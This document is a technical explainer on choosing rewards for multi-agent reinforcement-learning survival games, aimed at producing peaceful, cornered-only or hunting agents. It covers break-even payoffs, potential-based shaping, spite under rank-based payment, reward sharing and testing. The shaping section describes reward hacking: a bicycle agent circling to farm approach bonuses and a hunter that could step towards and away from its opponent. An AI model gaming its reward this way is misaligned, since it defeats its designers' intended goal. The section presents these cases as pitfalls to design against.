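A designer can run the break-even calculation backwards, by deciding when agents should attack and then solving for the payments that make attacking worthwhile only then. Take a two-player survival game like Fanti's, with a survival reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. As in the earlier simplified encounter, an agent either attacks, and one of the two dies at once, or leaves its opponent alone for T more steps. Let p be its chance of winning, K the kill reward, D the death penalty, c the cost of attacking and S the discounted value of T peaceful steps. If the first death ends the episode, attacking is worthwhile when

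pK − (1 − p)D − c > S

Suppose the odds are even, attacking carries no penalty of its own, the death penalty is 100, and the agent stands to lose 100 peaceful steps, with no further reward after them. Then S is 63.4, and the reward for a kill must exceed about 227 to make attacking worthwhile, compared with the 100 that Fanti used.

Only the ratios between the rewards and penalties matter, so a survival reward of 0.1, a death penalty of 10 and a kill reward of 22.7 define the same problem as values ten times as large. The smaller numbers may be easier for the second network to predict.

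The table gives one choice of settings for each of three aims. The behavior each choice should produce is predicted from the simplified encounter, not measured in an experiment.

| Aim | Kill reward | Death penalty | Cost per strike | Episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful agents | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | at the first death |
| Agents that fight only when cornered | 0 | 100 | 0 | at the first death |
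| Hunters | 200 | 0 | 0 | when both are dead |

### Peaceful agents

The condition that ends the episode matters most here. If the first death ends the episode and a kill earns no reward, an agent that kills another loses its own future survival rewards and gains nothing. Fanti's agents held their fire in both free-for-all runs with nearly these settings, so this is the safest of the three predictions. If the game has to continue after a death, the designer can get the same effect by giving the survivor no further reward.

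Adding a penalty for dying would make peace less secure. Suppose again that peace lasts 200 steps, a lone attacker always wins, and two attackers have even chances. Without a penalty, an agent earns 87 if both hold fire and nothing otherwise, so it never gains by attacking. With a penalty of 100, an agent facing an attacker gets −100 if it holds fire and −50 on average if it fights back. The game is now a Stag Hunt, and holding fire is the better choice only if the opponent holds fire more than about 37% of the time.

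Penalizing attacks is a poor substitute for the right ending condition because the penalty may have to be large. In Fanti's low game, where the killer keeps playing after a kill, a penalty of about 5 per fight would cancel the gain from killing a peaceful opponent. The penalty would have to exceed 46 to make holding fire the better choice even against an attacker.

A small penalty can be enough to deter attacks when a hit gives the attacker no reward. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents a beam that took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. Selfish agents fired it often at the start of training but quickly learned to stop. In the peaceful design, the 0.1 penalty is meant to deter attacks in the last few steps of an episode, when an agent has almost no future reward left to lose by attacking.

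These agents would defend themselves poorly. An agent under attack gets no extra reward for winning or losing the fight, so its best response is to run away.

### Agents that fight only when cornered

Suppose an agent is losing the race to stay alive: the zone will kill it in T steps, and its opponent will outlast it. If it waits, it collects T steps of survival reward and then pays the death penalty. If it attacks an equal opponent now, it pays the penalty half the time. When it wins, the episode ends and it never pays. With no kill reward, attacking is better when

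γ^T > (100 + D/2) / (100 + D)

The designer can therefore use the death penalty to set how desperate an agent must be.

| Death penalty | A doomed agent attacks an equal when it has |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 50 | fewer than 18 steps left |
| 100 | fewer than 29 steps left |
| 200 | fewer than 40 steps left |

Even a very large penalty would not raise the limit above 69 steps. An agent with better odds should attack earlier. With a penalty of 100 and an 80% chance of winning, the limit is 51 steps.

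Two agents with equal chances of outlasting each other would not fight under these settings, because a fight would give them the same odds, only sooner. A designer who wants them to compete for the last of the space could set the kill reward to 50, which would make them attack with about 18 steps left. This would also raise the limit for a doomed agent from 29 steps to 47.

This prediction is less certain than the one for peaceful agents. The healthier agent has no reason to start a fight unless it expects one, but it can also see the zone shrinking. If striking first gives an advantage, it should strike just before its opponent becomes desperate, which gives the opponent a reason to strike even earlier. Fights could begin well before the calculated limit, much as a known last round made war more common among language-model agents. Requiring many hits for a kill would reduce the advantage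 of striking first.

Agents also have to experience the end of the game often enough to learn from it. Fanti suggested concentrating training on the last phases, which the designer could do by starting some episodes with a small zone.

### Hunters

A designer who wants agents to hunt should let the killer keep playing, so that it continues to earn survival rewards after a kill. The next table shows how much difference this makes by giving the kill reward above which attacking yields more reward than 200 steps of peace with no further reward at the end. As before, a lone survivor lives 250 steps.

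| Rules | Wins 30% of fights | Wins 50% | Wins 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer plays on, no death penalty | 197 | 81 | 16 |
| Kill ends the episode, no death penalty | 289 | 173 | 108 |
| Kill ends the episode, death penalty of 100 | 522 | 273 | 133 |

The column for 30% matters most early in training, when an agent's attacks often fail. A kill reward of 200 would barely be enough to keep such an agent fighting if the killer keeps playing after the kill. The same reward would be far too small if the kill ends the episode and dying carries a penalty of 100.

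An agent that finds attacking worthwhile might still wait for an opponent to come within reach. With a kill reward of 200 and even odds, a fight is worth about 59 points more than peace. Discounting reduces that gain to about 36 points if the fight is 50 steps away and to 8 if it is 200 steps away. Seeking out the opponent is therefore worth up to 28 points, minus the value of any healing items the agent skips on the way.

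Training would probably produce opportunists first and hunters only much later, if the agents can control their movements well enough to catch anyone. Even then, the number of kills might stay low. Both agents learn from the same network, so as they get better at chasing they may also get better at keeping away, as the agents in Agar.io did.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

A hunter that rarely catches anything has little reward to learn from, so a designer may want to reward it for getting closer, but such bonuses can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, and it ended up circling its starting point. A hunter rewarded for each approach could likewise step towards its opponent and back again for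 the whole episode.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid the problem. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The bonus for moving from s to the next situation, s′, is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 10 when the opponent is in reach and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.99. Stepping into reach gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. Stepping back out one step later gives −10, which is discounted to −9.9, so the round trip adds nothing to the agent's total discounted reward.

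Over an episode of N steps, the potentials in between cancel in the same way, and the discounted bonuses add up to

γ^N Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

If the potential is 0 at the end, only the second term remains, and the agent can't influence it. Every policy's return then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Straka and Schmid's rewards for land, army and castles in Generals.io had this form.

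A plain kill bonus can make killing worthwhile when it wasn't before, because it lacks the later penalties that potential-based shaping applies. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the killer plays on, and the potential rises from 0 to 100 when the opponent dies. Shaping adds 99 to the reward for the kill. It then subtracts 1 at each later step until the last, when the potential returns to 0 and it subtracts 100. Discounted to the moment of the kill, these penalties total exactly 99, which cancels the bonus. If the kill ends the episode, the potential must be 0 at that step, so potential-based shaping can't add any reward for the kill.

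Designers can easily distort the intended rewards by leaving a nonzero potential at the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 and the other 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, respectively, an agent with a discount factor above about 0.1 will choose the ending worth 0. In a survival game, a designer might set the potential to the health the opponent has lost, to teach agents to fight. If the potential stays at 100 when the opponent dies and the episode ends, the designer has accidentally added a reward for killing.

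Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that adding potential-based bonuses does not change the equilibria when several agents are learning. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that no other form of bonus preserves the equilibria in every game. Another form may still preserve them in a particular game, but the designer would have to check.

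Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game where one agent can guarantee both a payoff of 9. Otherwise, both get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. They trained pairs of Q-learners 100 times with each type of bonus.

| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The payoff of 10 about 72% of the time |
| Potentials that favor matching | The payoff of 10 every time |
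| Potentials that favor mismatching | The safe payoff of 9 |
| A plain bonus for mismatching | The payoff of −10 |

The misleading potentials made the agents lose a point but, unlike the plain bonus, couldn't make them settle on the mismatch, because it isn't an equilibrium. This suggests that shaping could do more than speed up learning in a game where both peace and war are stable, such as the cornered design. Potentials that are higher while both agents are healthy might steer learning towards peace without changing an agent's reasons to fight when cornered.

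Agents still need to explore when a designer shapes their rewards. *ARMS* (2026), which presents an automatic shaping method for games with rare rewards, reports that agents settled on poor behavior less often when they explored more.

### Why paying by rank encourages spite

Rewarding agents by rank can encourage attacks, because an agent can improve its rank by making others do worse. A designer may still prefer a ranking because it doesn't require carefully chosen reward amounts. For example, suppose two agents would survive 280 and 300 steps. If each step earns a fixed amount and no items are at stake, the weaker agent gains nothing from the other's death. If the reward depends on who survives longest, the weaker agent can move from last place to first by killing the other at step 250.

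*Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, written by Caspar Oesterheld for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how ranking the programs submitted to a contest can reward them for harming each other. Suppose a program can secretly lower its opponent's score by 100 points without lowering its own. A program that cares only about its own score has no reason to do this, but one that cares about its rank should do it even if it loses a little of its own score. With only two entrants, ranking makes the contest zero-sum. In a large field, harming a random opponent helps less, because that opponent is unlikely to be a close rival.

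Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group, and the organizers rank it only within its own. No program then competes for rank with an opponent it can harm. The organizers learn less about each program, because with 40 entrants, each would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also restore the incentive to harm opponents by publishing a combined ranking, so the organizers may have to withhold some scores.

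The same idea works for a survival game, where a designer can run many rooms at once and compare each agent only with agents in other rooms. An agent then has no reason to kill to improve its rank, but it may still kill for food or space.

Even if no reward depends on rank, a designer who trains many agents and then keeps the top few can also favor those that do well at their opponents' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "undesirable dispositions from competition" among the risks of such selection pressures. It recommends evaluating AI agents against diverse co-players and studying how the environment's design affects them. Choosing agents by their own scores against a fixed set of opponents would at least stop them from gaining by harming the other candidates.

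### Sharing rewards

A designer can also make each agent's reward depend partly on how well the others do. The simplest way is for each of two agents to give the other a share x of everything it earns. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that attacks a peaceful opponent earns 4 and would keep 4(1 − x). If it holds fire instead, it ends up with 3, which is more if x is above 25%. Against an attacker, holding fire brings 4x and fighting back brings 1, so holding fire is again better if x is above 25%. This is another form of the rule of Rosseau and colleagues. Before sharing, holding fire lowers the agent's reward by 1 point and raises its opponent's by 3, so it is the better choice if the agent values the opponent's points at more than a third of its own.

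*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general measure, the largest share of its own rewards that each agent can keep while cooperation is still its best choice, whatever the others do. Here it is 75%. A high figure means that a dilemma is easy to resolve.

Reward sharing looks less promising in Fanti's low and high games. By the payoffs calculated earlier, sharing about 6% of rewards in the low game, or 7% in the high one, removes the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent. To also remove the incentive to attack an opponent that is expected to attack, the agents would have to share half of everything, so that both receive the same reward. In these games, a one-sided attack and a mutual fight both leave one survivor, so not fighting back doesn't increase the pair's combined reward. Light sharing can therefore help peaceful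 agents stay peaceful, but it gives an agent no reason to hold fire if it expects an attack.

With more players, agents may need to share more of their rewards to make cooperation worthwhile. Willis and colleagues found that agents in some large groups would have to share almost all their rewards. In others, the right choice of who shares with whom keeps the required amount from growing with the group. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends this measure of required sharing from simple payoff tables to games that unfold over many steps.

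McKee and colleagues use a more flexible rule, based on what psychologists call social value orientation. They express the split of rewards as an angle:

θ = arctan( average reward of the others / own reward )

A designer can set how selfish each agent is by giving it a target angle. The angle compares the agent's own reward with the average reward of the others. Equal rewards give 45°, and if the agent earns 3 while the others average 1, the angle is about 18°. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between the actual angle and its target. A target of 0° makes it selfish, and one of 90° makes it act only for the others' benefit.

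McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In HarvestPatch, a version of the commons game, agents do best if they leave the last apple in each patch. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. The equality score is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one earns everything.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch: group return | Equality | Cleanup: group return | Equality |
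|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that weighted their own and others' rewards equally achieved little in either game. The purely altruistic groups earned much more, but a few agents got most of the reward and the rest got little or none. Mixed groups shared their earnings far more evenly. Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing, so they report the lowest individual return alongside the group's total.

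These results don't show that sharing rewards reduces attacks, because the selfish agents had already stopped firing. They had failed to learn to leave apples unpicked and to clean the river. In one mixed HarvestPatch population, agents with higher target angles also kept further away from the others. In a survival game, keeping that distance would by itself lower the number of kills.

### What happens when a peaceful agent meets an attacker?

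Baker objects to training agents that always cooperate, because there is no guarantee of how an agent that has met only cooperation in training will behave when attacked. The objection applies to all the peaceful designs above, especially full sharing, since an agent that treats its opponent's income as its own has no reason to resist.

Baker's experiments suggest that designers should vary how much reward agents share during training. Agents learned to retaliate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when they had trained with randomly varied sharing, but never did when Baker moved the shares towards an equal split and gave them full information about the shares. Training the agents against earlier versions of themselves was also crucial.

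Baker kept one agent in a group of three out of the game until the last round, then paired it with an opponent it had never played. The agent defected more often if it had seen that opponent defect against others.

A designer who wants agents like these must also give them memory and let them see who attacked whom, neither of which Fanti's agents had. It is simpler to include some attackers in training, but too many would again make peaceful agents strike first to avoid being attacked. In the Stag Hunt version of the survival game, attacking becomes the better choice when more than about 63% of opponents attack, and an agent that starts out unsure of its opponents may start attacking well below that level.

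### Testing the design

A designer can test the rewards by changing one setting at a time. For hunters, the designer could keep the ending condition and death penalty fixed and try kill rewards of 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400. The predicted threshold at even odds is 81, so most of the change in aggression should appear between 50 and 100. If it appears elsewhere, the assumptions about the odds or the length of peace are probably wrong.

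Changing one setting at a time can't show whether its effect depends on another setting. To separate the effects of the kill reward and the death penalty, a designer could train agents with neither, with each alone, and with both. With ten runs of each version and Fanti's ten million steps per run, the simulation would take about three and a half days on Fanti's laptop, not counting network updates. Hunters would probably need much longer runs. The designer should compare runs rather than episodes, because even a thousand episodes from one run reflect the chance events of a single training history.

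The designer should log chances to attack as well as attacks. Suppose the agents in two versions each strike an opponent 18 times per episode. If agents spend 20 steps within reach of an opponent in one version and 200 in the other, their attack rates are 90% and 9%. To detect hunting, the designer can place an opponent in view but out of reach, with no items nearby, and measure whether the agent moves closer. Repeating the scene without the opponent shows how much of that movement would have happened anyway.

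| Design | Attack rate with an opponent in reach | Movement towards an opponent out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Near zero throughout | None |
| Cornered | Near zero until about 29 steps are left, then high for the agent that is losing | Only near the end |
| Hunters | High throughout | Frequent |

For the cornered design, the designer also needs to log both agents' health and the size of the zone at each strike. Without this data, the designer can't distinguish an agent that attacks because it is doomed from one that attacks at random late in the game.

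Finally, the designer should test the trained agents against opponents they have not met: agents from other runs, agents trained under other rewards, and programs that always attack or never do. A program that attacks once and then stops would show whether an agent can stop fighting when its opponent does. The designer should decide before training what counts as success, for instance an attack rate below 5% against peaceful opponents in at least nine of ten runs. An agent that never strikes back would pass that test, so the designer needs a different measure against programs that always attack, such as how long the agent survives.
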